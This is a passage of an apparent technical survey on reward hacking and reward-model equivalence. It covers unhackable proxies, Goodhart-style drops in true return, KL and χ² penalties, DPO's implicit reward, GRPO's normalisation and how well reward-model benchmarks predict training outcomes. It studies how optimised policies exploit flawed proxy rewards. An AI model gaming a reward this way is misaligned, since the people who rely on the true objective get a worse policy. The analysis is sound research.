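Suppose the dynamics and the discount factor stay fixed, and an engineer trains a policy on a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one. The engineer wants to know that whenever training raises the return under the proxy, the true return doesn't fall. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. Two policies can still have equal returns under one reward and different returns under the other.

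In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom ignores the kitchen but never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of clean rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic reverses some rankings, because it puts a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

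Even the first proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 both to the owner and under the proxy. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten is worth 1.9 to the owner but only 0.9 under the proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that two rewards can be unhackable over all policies only if they order all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

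This follows from the geometry of occupancy measures. Let a and b be the directions in which the two returns rise fastest, each of length 1, with an angle θ between them. Moving along a − b raises the first return and lowers the second, both at rates proportional to 1 − cos θ. Unless θ is zero, the two returns therefore rank the policies before and after the move in opposite orders. Such a pair of policies always exists, because a policy that takes every action some of the time can be moved slightly in any direction.

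This argument needs only a small region of policies, so it doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. The argument can fail for a finite list of policies, because the move may lead to a policy that isn't on the list. Skalse and colleagues state that, for such a list, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither equivalent to it nor indifferent between all policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by requiring that the occupancy measures not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a reward that isn't indifferent must prefer one of them, so two such rewards either agree or rank the policies in opposite orders.

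The same paper considers an agent that has the right reward but plans with the wrong dynamics. Much as with rewards, over large sets of policies, a model of the dynamics that doesn't order policies correctly will rank some pair backwards unless it rates all policies equally. For finite sets, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable partner for a reward don't guarantee a safe model. The geometric argument used for rewards doesn't apply because returns are linear in the reward but not in the dynamics.

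Skalse and colleagues describe their definition of an unhackable proxy as arguably too strict. A proxy fails it by reversing the true reward's ranking of two policies, even if training would never produce them. A reversal also counts when it involves a policy with a high true return and a low proxy return, which is mostly harmless because training is unlikely to find that policy. Whether a hackable proxy does damage in practice depends on which policies training reaches.

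### Goodhart's law as geometry

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* tests for one version of it, in which optimising a proxy first raises the true return and then lowers it. This drop occurred in 19.3% of the experiments, which covered grids, trees and random environments, with proxies at various distances from the true reward.

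The drop can be followed exactly in the two-room world. Let the proxy be R plus a bonus of 1.5 for each step from room 0 to room 1. Training by steepest ascent starts at some point in the triangle of occupancy measures and heads in the proxy's direction until it meets an edge. It then slides along the edge towards the corner with the higher proxy return. For an agent that starts by acting at random, the path is as follows:

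| Point on the path | Return under the proxy | Return under R |
|---|---|---|
| Start, acting at random | 9.13 | 5.00 |
| Meets the edge | 12.64 | 6.74 |
| End, alternating between the rooms | 13.16 | 5.26 |

The angle between R and the proxy is 43°, so the first leg raises both returns. At the edge the path turns by 82°, after which the return under the proxy keeps rising but the return under R falls. With a bonus of 1 instead of 1.5, the angle is 33°. The path then meets the same edge but follows it in the other direction, to the policy of going to room 1 and staying there, and the return under R keeps rising until it reaches 10. The direction changes when the bonus passes 1.11. A slightly worse proxy can therefore produce a much worse policy, with no warning during the first leg.

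*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proposes an early-stopping method that provably avoids the drop. The triangle illustrates how such a rule can work. Suppose the engineer knows that the true reward lies within some angle of the proxy. The true return then can't fall on a leg if that angle plus the turn is at most 90°. With a known angle of 43°, training would stop at the edge and keep the 6.74.

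However, the same rule can stop training too early. With the bonus of 1, the turn is 87°, so the rule would stop at a return of 6.99 and miss the higher return of 10. The engineer also needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, even though the true reward is usually unknown.

### Small average errors and large regret

Engineers more often know a reward model's average error, ε, on data like its training data. The same argument as for EPIC's bound shows that regret is at most 2Kε/(1 − γ), where K again limits how many times more probable a step can be under a policy than in the data. As with EPIC, regret shrinks to zero as ε does if K stays fixed, but no particular value of ε is safe for all data, because the error may be concentrated on a step that is rare in the data.

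Suppose the data come from a base policy that stays in room 0 on 1% of its opportunities and never leaves room 1. With later steps discounted as usual, staying in room 0 makes up about 0.1% of its steps. A reward model that gives 2 instead of 0 for this step, and is correct everywhere else, has an average error of 0.002. But the best policy under this model stays in room 0 forever and has a regret of 10, the largest possible. The bound guarantees a regret below 1 only if the average error is below 0.00005. The same weakness appeared in the EPIC experiments with Mirage, a handwritten reward.

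Regularisation, a common safeguard, penalises the agent for departing from the base policy. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the agent's actions, of the logarithm of each action's probability under the agent's policy divided by its probability under the base policy. With a penalty of weight 1, the agent in this example takes only 2.7% of its opportunities to stay in room 0, and its true return is 9.97.

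The protection disappears if the step is rarer. If the base policy stays in room 0 once in 10,000 opportunities, the reward model can give 200 for staying and still have an average error of 0.002. The penalty for always staying is log 10,000, or 9.2 per step, so the agent stays forever and gets a true return of 0. For a fixed average error, the possible error at a step grows in proportion to the step's rarity, while the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm. No single KL weight is safe for all data, although limiting the size of the reward model's outputs would make one possible.

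Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a penalty that grows faster. They object that unhackability demands too much of a proxy, and require only that it correlate with the true reward on the steps a base policy takes. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. They define hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true return than the base policy does. This definition excludes −R as a proxy for R, because the two are negatively correlated.

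Their penalty is based on the χ² divergence between occupancy measures, which is the average squared relative change in how often each step occurs, with the average taken over the base policy's steps. They prove that the proxy's gain minus a penalty of this kind gives a lower limit on the true gain. To see where such a limit comes from, measure both rewards in standard deviations on the base policy's steps, and let r be their correlation. The proxy then splits into r times the true reward and a remainder of size √(1 − r²) that is uncorrelated with it. Changing the policy can shift the average of the remainder by at most its size times √χ², so

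true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²)/r.

When the correlation is 0.9 and a policy always takes a step that makes up 1% of the base policy's steps, the formula guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds 4.3 standard deviations. If the step makes up only 0.01% of the base policy's steps, the gain must exceed 43.6 standard deviations, while the KL penalty would only double.

Comparing occupancy measures instead of action probabilities also matters, because one unusual action can take an agent to states the base policy never visits, where its later actions may all look ordinary. A penalty on action probabilities counts only the unusual action, whereas a penalty on occupancy measures counts all the time the agent spends in those states.

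The guarantee depends on the correlation r, which can't be calculated without the true reward, and a small average error doesn't ensure that r is high. In the two-room example with an error of 0.002, r is −1, because the true reward varies on the base policy's steps only when the agent stays in room 0, which is where the reward model is wrong. The error has to be small compared with how much the true reward varies, and the true reward may vary very little under a competent base policy.

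Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and a language model trained on human feedback. Penalties on occupancy gave higher true returns than penalties on actions in every environment. The χ² version was generally less sensitive than KL to the choice of weight, and often reached a higher true return.

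## 2023 to 2026: when two language-model reward models are equivalent

Most language-model training uses a much simpler decision process than the two-room world. The state is a prompt x, such as a question. The action is a whole answer y, and the episode then ends. A reward model gives the answer a number r(x, y). To build one, engineers usually take a language model and add a small linear layer that outputs that number, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes.

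They then fit the scores to people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ can be written as

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Adding a number c(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x leaves this probability unchanged. This change is called a prompt-wise shift, and even unlimited comparisons determine the reward only up to such a shift. The log odds of each choice equal the difference between the two answers' rewards, so two reward models that predict the same choice probabilities for every pair of answers to a prompt can differ only by a constant for that prompt.

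Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that potential shaping in this one-step process is exactly a prompt-wise shift. Since final states have zero potential, the bonus is −Φ(x). In the 2022 catalogue, noisy comparisons of whole paths left less freedom because people could compare paths from different starting states. Here each prompt is a separate starting state, and nobody compares answers to different prompts.

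Like all potential shaping, a prompt-wise shift preserves the order of policies.

### Training with a KL penalty

Engineers usually train the language model to maximise reward minus a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy π_ref, which is typically the model before this stage of training. For one prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))],

where the sum runs over all answers and β is the weight of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

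π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero if π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the optimum. A prompt-wise shift c(x) multiplies every exp(r/β), and therefore Z(x), by exp(c(x)/β), so this factor cancels in π\*.

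For two answers, the formula implies that the log odds under the optimal policy equal the log odds under the reference policy plus the reward difference divided by β. Suppose the reference policy gives the better answer 10% of the time, the rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. The optimal policy then gives the better answer only 23% of the time. If the rewards are 3 and 0 instead, the optimal policy gives the better answer 69% of the time.

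### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the formula for r to avoid training a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, substitutes the formula into the Bradley-Terry model. Both answers have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels, leaving the probability of each human choice in terms of the policy alone. Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The policy then doubles as a reward model, with the implicit reward

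r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every class of rewards related by prompt-wise shifts has a member of this form, the one with Z(x) = 1. With two equally likely reference answers and β = 1, rewards of (1, 0) and (11, 10) both become (0.38, −0.62). DPO thus selects a canonical form, much as EPIC does, but DPO's depends on β and the reference policy.

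The choice among equivalent rewards can still affect learning. Rafailov and colleagues note that, in ordinary reinforcement learning, leaving out the term β log Z(x) doesn't change the optimum but can make updates noisy and training unstable. Earlier teams reduced the noise by subtracting the reward of a human-written answer to the same prompt.

Implicit and explicit reward models can represent the same reward classes, but they may learn different ones. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared the two kinds after training them on the same preference data. On a set of mathematics problems, the explicit models chose the right answer 98.8% of the time and the implicit ones 51.5%, barely better than chance.

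Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO matches KL-regularised training only if the optimal policy gives the preferred answer more often than the other, a condition that fails in the 23% example. They are right that DPO can reduce its loss while the policy still favours the worse answer. But the formula linking reward and policy holds in that case too. With unlimited preference data that follows the Bradley-Terry model, DPO and KL-regularised training have the same optimum, the 23% policy. The example is therefore better evidence that a KL penalty can preserve a reference policy's bias towards worse answers than that the two methods have different goals.

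### Treating each token as an action

Language models write answers one token (a word or part of one) at a time, so *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Later rewards are not discounted here, and the shaping bonuses for a whole answer again add up to −Φ(x). Shaping the token rewards therefore changes an answer's total reward only by a prompt-wise shift.

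In this setting, DPO's implicit reward for a token satisfies

β log(π\*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V\*(s') − V\*(s),

where V\* is the optimal value, including the KL penalty. The implicit reward is thus the original reward shaped with the ideal potential, the optimal value function, so in principle it already includes each token's effect on the rest of the answer.

One illustration altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The implicit rewards singled out the tokens containing these errors, although DPO training had used only judgements of whole summaries. A single hand-picked example doesn't establish how reliably DPO finds errors.

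*RED* (2024) uses the same freedom to spread an ordinary reward model's score over the tokens, rewarding each token by how much it changes the score. Suppose the model scores the prompt alone at 0.5, the half-finished answer at 0.8 and the finished answer at 1. The first half of the answer then gets a reward of 0.3 and the second half 0.2. The total of 0.5 differs from the original score of 1 only by the score of the prompt alone, which is the same for every answer to that prompt.

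### Equivalence depends on how the reward is used

Engineers can also use a reward model without any training, by sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the probability that this procedure returns a particular answer. If there are no ties, it is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the probability that a random sample scores no higher than that answer and G is the probability that it scores strictly lower. Any increasing transformation of the rewards within a prompt does not change F or G.

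The table shows how often each procedure gives the better of two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy.

| Procedure | Rewards (1, 0) | Rewards (11, 10) | Rewards (2, 0) | Changes to the reward that never affect the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularised training, β = 1 | 73% | 73% | 88% | Prompt-wise shifts |
| Best of 2 samples | 75% | 75% | 75% | Any increasing transformation within each prompt |
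| Maximising reward without a penalty | 100% | 100% | 100% | Any change that keeps the best answers to each prompt |

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. *RRC* (2026), which builds rewards from rankings, argues that reinforcement learning also needs the gaps between rewards to be proportional to the gaps in quality. A correct ranking is enough to choose the best of n answers, but KL-regularised training also depends on the gaps between rewards.

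A difference in scale is easy to correct if it is the same for every prompt. As Lamparth and colleagues note, multiplying the reward by a number has the same effect as dividing β by it. Rewards of (2, 0) with β = 2 therefore give the same policy as (1, 0) with β = 1, and a team that tunes β for each reward model can treat the two as equivalent. However, no single β can correct a scale that varies between prompts. If the rewards are (2, 0) on one prompt and (1, 0) on another, the policy gives the better answers probabilities of 88% and 73% with β = 1, or 73% and 62% with β = 2.

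The scale of a reward model's scores can change a great deal while their ranking changes little. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned a reward model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers to prefer the more polite one. Before fine-tuning, it scored sound advice above harmful advice in all 799 test pairs, by an average of 37.1 points. Afterwards it did so in 90.5% of pairs, and the average lead was 3.0 points. With β = 10 and two equally likely answers, the sound answer would be chosen 98% of the time with a lead of 37.1, and 57% of the time with a lead of 3.0.

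Some training algorithms remove the scale of the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in its standard form, samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Rewards of (1, 0) and (2, 0) therefore lead to identical updates. But some increasing transformations do change the update. Rewards of (2, 1, 0) become (1.22, 0, −1.22), while (4, 1, 0) become (1.37, −0.39, −0.98), so the middle answer goes from neutral to discouraged.

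*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) illustrates which reward differences GRPO removes. The study scored identical answers under pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender they indicated. Part of the difference in score was a constant advantage for one version of the prompt, which GRPO removes. But answers also scored higher under the version the language model had written them for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. GRPO does not remove this bonus, so it rewards the model for tailoring its answers to race and gender.

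### Comparing rewards within prompts

Prompt-wise shifts make direct comparison of scores unreliable. Suppose one reward model gives (1, 0) on each of two prompts, and another gives (11, 10) on the first and (1, 0) on the second. They predict the same human choices and produce the same KL-regularised policy, but the correlation between their scores is only 0.10. Centring subtracts each prompt's average reward from its scores. Both models then give (0.5, −0.5) on both prompts, and the correlation is 1.

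The opposite error is also possible. If one model gives (11, 10) and (1, 0) and another gives (10, 11) and (0, 1), the raw correlation is 0.98, although the models disagree about which answer is better for each prompt. After centring the scores within each prompt, the correlation is −1.

Centring is the one-step version of the canonical forms in EPIC and STARC. The episode ends with the answer, so value-adjusted levelling reduces to r(x, y) − V(x), where V(x) is the average reward of a fixed policy's answers to prompt x.

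Differences between prompts can account for much of the variation in real reward models' scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, estimated that these differences explained 34% to 64% of the variance in six reward models' scores on one dataset. For human ratings of the same answers, the estimate was about zero.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, centre rewards using the reference policy's average and measure the mean squared difference between the results. This equals half the mean squared difference between the two models' reward gaps, taken over pairs of answers drawn independently from the reference policy. They show that a small value of this error, ε, limits regret when the policy stays close enough to the data. For a policy that always picks the answer with the highest learned reward, the argument behind EPIC's bound gives a regret of at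 most

2√(Kε),

where K again measures how well the data, here samples from the reference policy, cover the learned policy and the best one. If either policy always gives an answer that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 samples, ε must be below 0.000025 to guarantee a regret below 1. Long answers are usually far rarer than that, so the guarantee has little practical force for a policy free to choose any answer.

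Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change this error, but rescaling the rewards does, which suits KL-regularised training with a fixed β. If β will be tuned, an engineer could first divide each centred reward by its overall size, as STARC does. For best-of-n selection, the engineer would only need to compare how the rewards rank responses to the same prompt.

Pukdee and colleagues use a similar measure, the mean squared difference between reward gaps on the pairs in a preference dataset. They study datasets whose preferred answer is the best of N samples. If the rejected answer is an independent sample, the Bradley-Terry model learns

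r(x, y) = log(P_best(y|x)/P_base(y|x)) + c(x),

where P_base is the distribution of single samples and P_best is the distribution of the best of N. When each answer is individually rare, this is close to (N − 1) log F plus a constant for the prompt. The learned gap between the top answer and a median one is then about 0.7 for N = 2 and 4.9 for N = 8, whatever the true gap is. Both datasets teach the same ranking but produce different policies under KL-regularised training with the same β. If β is 1 and the reference policy is P_base, the optimal policy is exactly the best-of-N distribution.

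Engineers usually take the rejected answer from the same N samples. No exact formula exists for that case, but Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the rewards are bounded and the rejected answer is chosen at random from the other samples, the measure of difference between the learned reward and the formula shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N − 1).

### When the shift matters

Engineers also use reward models to select training data by keeping the highest-scoring answers from a pool covering many prompts. A prompt-wise shift can change this selection. If two prompts each have one answer with reward 1 and one with reward 0, the top half of the pool contains the better answer to each prompt. After adding 10 to both rewards for the first prompt, the top half contains both of that prompt's answers instead.

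Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the effect on 378 prompts with four answers each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping the top 30% by raw score gave average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 for six reward models, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Centring each prompt's scores on those of separately generated answers lowered the averages by 0.07 to 0.33 points without changing any ranking within a prompt. The raw scores therefore contained useful information about which prompts had good answers, even in models trained only on comparisons, which do not determine c(x).

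Training can give a reward model more information about how answers to different prompts compare. One experiment compared otherwise identical models trained with and without a term that fits each prompt's average score to its average human rating. In the larger of two model sizes, adding the term lowered the share of pairs within prompts ranked correctly from 76.1% to 75.3%, but raised the average rating of answers selected across prompts by 0.118 points. It is unclear whether this matters for the final language model, since a preliminary test found no difference between fine-tuning on data selected with raw scores and with centred scores.

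Lee and colleagues study the opposite case, where ratings contain prompt-specific disturbances unrelated to the answers. Fitting differences between ratings removes these disturbances, while a model fitted directly to the ratings may learn them. For linear models, though, neither method is always better, because fitting differences can also make the estimates noisier.

### Changing a reward on purpose

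A reward model fitted to comparisons may give large rewards for improvements that hardly matter. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) give the example of two answers that people prefer to a reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, KL-regularised training multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by about 10, though most people would see little difference between them.

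They propose training on

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt. This is the logarithm of the probability that a person prefers y to the reference answer. In the example, it multiplies the odds by only 1.01, so training has more to gain from improving poor answers.

Subtracting r_ref(x) is essential because adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards can change the differences between them after a non-linear transformation. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, if log σ were applied directly to rewards of 1 and 0, the trained model would give the better answer 59% of the time. With rewards of 11 and 10, it would do so almost exactly 50% of the time, so training would have practically no effect on that prompt.

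Combining reward models creates another problem with scale. Suppose one model gives two answers rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1.5. The second answer has the higher total, 1.5 to 1. Doubling the first model's rewards doesn't change how it ranks the answers, but the first answer now has the higher total, 2 to 1.5.

Adding raw rewards also lets a high reward on one measure make up for a low reward on another. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness with one that beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw rewards add up to the same total, but adding their transformed rewards favours the first answer by a factor of about 1.8. This is the ratio of the probabilities that each answer is good on both measures, 0.81 and 0.4455, if the two judgements are independent.

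In experiments with a small language model, the transformed sum gave larger improvements than the raw sum at every strength of KL penalty. Other language models judged the answers, and one of them was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so the results are weaker evidence of what people would prefer than human judgments would be.

Engineers also edit rewards to remove a known bias, such as a preference for long answers. A length penalty depends on the answer, so it isn't a prompt-wise shift and will generally change more about the optimal policy than answer length. Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model, subtracting 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Neither side effect occurred without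 the penalty.

Prompt-wise shifts can also distort the measurement of such a bias. If some prompts call for long answers and have a high c(x), scores rise with length across the dataset even if length doesn't affect the score within any prompt. Lamparth and colleagues therefore also define a centred measure of how much a reward depends on length, and prompt-wise shifts cannot change this measure.

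## 2023 to 2026: testing whether language-model reward models agree

Two language-model reward models are equivalent for KL-regularised training if their scores differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Reward models fitted to real data never meet this condition exactly, so engineers need a way to measure how much two models differ. Most use accuracy, which is how often a reward model gives the higher score to the answer a benchmark's designers consider better.

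### Accuracy on held-out answers

*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. In most areas the reward model must give one good answer a higher score than three bad ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest average in the published results, 84.1%. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that it still led the leaderboard. Its lowest score is 66.3%, on precise instructions such as answering without the letter u.

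Accuracy depends only on how a reward model orders the answers to each prompt. It correctly ignores prompt-wise shifts, but it also ignores the gaps between scores, which affect KL-regularised training. The questions with several right answers are an exception. For example, when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model does better if the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Prompt-wise shifts and changes of scale don't affect this comparison.

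In these tests, the same answer counts as better for every user. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark in which the best answer depends on what the user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then four prompts, each suited to one answer. For a question about armed robbery, a short formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a long casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Among 24 reward models, the best ranked 69.97% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best score for picking the right answer out of four was 49.27%.

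Each prompt also came in three phrasings. A reward model should rank the answers the same way for all three, and checking this doesn't require knowing which answer is right. The model with the best pairwise accuracy gave identical rankings for 57.95% of the prompts. A large language model prompted to rank all four answers at once had nearly the same pairwise accuracy but gave identical rankings for only 16.34%. Zhou and Li did not test whether reward models with high scores train better policies, and they caution that language models wrote all the material.

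*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) compares two reward models on the answers they disagree about most, and uses an oracle to decide which model is right. The table shows the results for four reward models that appear in all three studies.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 accuracy | RMGAP pairs ranked correctly | Disputes in which the oracle agreed |
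|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 68.0% | 24.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9% | 67.3% | 49.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 64.7% | 44.1% |

The competition's ranking is almost the reverse of RewardBench 2's. The oracle agreed with the winner, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, in 91.6% of disputes, but the model scores only 75.8% on RewardBench 2. Each dispute has a winner and a loser, so the figures average about 50% however good the models are, and a figure of 24.9% does not mean that a model is usually wrong. The competition is meant to find rare, large errors that an average over ordinary prompts can miss, but the reliability of its ranking depends on that of its oracle.

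### Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

How well a reward model's accuracy predicts its usefulness depends on the use. *RewardBench 2* had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven other benchmarks, and found a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy and the quality of the chosen answers. It also used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Very inaccurate reward models produced poor policies, but among those from the policy's own lineage, one that scored 49.8 on the benchmark produced about as good a policy as one that scored 68.5. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found that, among the top models of the time, a higher score on the original RewardBench was associated with worse results after training.

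Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give one explanation. Policy-gradient training makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the policy's average reward for that prompt. If the policy's likely answers all have nearly the same reward, the policy hardly changes.

They measure this with the reward variance, v, which is the variance of the rewards for the policy's own answers, averaged over the training prompts. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least a constant times

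v^(−1/3),

where v is the variance at the start of training. Reducing v by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score. A small gradient at the start would not be enough to prove it, because the gradient might grow quickly. The proof rules this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too.

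This variance can be arbitrarily small even when a reward model is perfectly accurate. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, from best to worst, and the policy gives A and B equally often and almost never gives C or D. One reward model scores the answers 1, 0.98, 0.02 and 0. It ranks them correctly, but most of its range separates A and B from the two answers the policy rarely gives. Another model scores them 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.9, which ranks three of the six pairs wrongly. The gap between A and B is 50 times as large under this inaccurate model, so without a KL penalty, training on it moves the policy towards A about 50 times as fast.

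With a KL penalty, the gap also affects the final policy. If β is 0.1, the optimal policy under the accurate model gives A only 55% of the time, compared with almost 100% under the inaccurate one.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for policies that store a separate number for each answer. For any starting policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can raise it quickly. They also prove that one reward model can be better than another for training one policy but worse for training a different policy, because the variance of a model's rewards depends on which answers the policy gives. Choosing the best of n samples depends only on how the reward model orders the answers, so a perfectly accurate model is always optimal for that purpose.

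The theorems concern ordinary policy gradient with exact gradients. Standard GRPO removes the scale of the rewards, which also removes the difference in the example with A and B. Razin and colleagues nevertheless report that their theory's implications held in experiments with both GRPO and RLOO, a simpler algorithm they used for most of their tests.

The main experiment used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Five reward models were trained on pairs of answers that ArmoRM had labelled, and the share of pairs that came from the policy about to be trained varied between them. A sixth was made by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. All the rewards were on a common scale.

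| Reward | Variance on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

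After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. In the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model could raise the true reward faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall.

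These correlations come from only six reward models. Among the five trained ones, accuracy on the policy's answers rises with variance, so only the artificial sixth model distinguishes between the two explanations. The last column matters more in practice, because benchmarks mostly use answers from other models, and the trained reward model that did best on those answers did worst on the policy's own.

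In a further experiment with four public reward models, which one produced the best policy depended on the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its score the most, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise to match.

A reward model that ranks two answers wrongly may still push the policy in a useful direction. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) therefore weights each error by the harm it does to policy-gradient training. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, this weighted accuracy usually predicts a policy's performance better than plain accuracy does, though its correlation with performance can still be weak.

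### Scoring every possible one-token answer

A benchmark tests a reward model on answers that somebody has chosen. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, instead scored every token in a model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This takes about 128,000 scores for a reward model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Gemma.

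One study compared ten leading reward models using Kendall's τ, which is the share of token pairs that two models rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Every pair of models was positively correlated, but some much more strongly than others. Two models tended to be more alike if they had similar positions on the RewardBench leaderboard, and more alike still if they shared a base model, the language model from which training started. These two factors explained 80% of the variation in the correlations.

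τ depends only on the order of the tokens and gives every pair equal weight. Most of the vocabulary consists of word fragments, foreign words and pieces of computer code that no trained policy would give as an answer. Two reward models can therefore have a high τ and still disagree about the few answers that training would favour.

Two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, differed in their top answers. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "freedom". The Gemma model's lowest-ranked answers were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model's were mostly code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately often in answers that people rejected as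 unsafe.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, used psychologists' word lists to measure how the base model affects a reward model. One list covers agency ("success", "skills") and the other covers communion ("love", "friends"). Half of the 54 prompts were positive, such as the question about the greatest thing ever, and half were negative, such as one about the worst thing ever. On the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, both differences were reversed. The ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models. The base models' next-word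 probabilities showed the same difference before any reward training.

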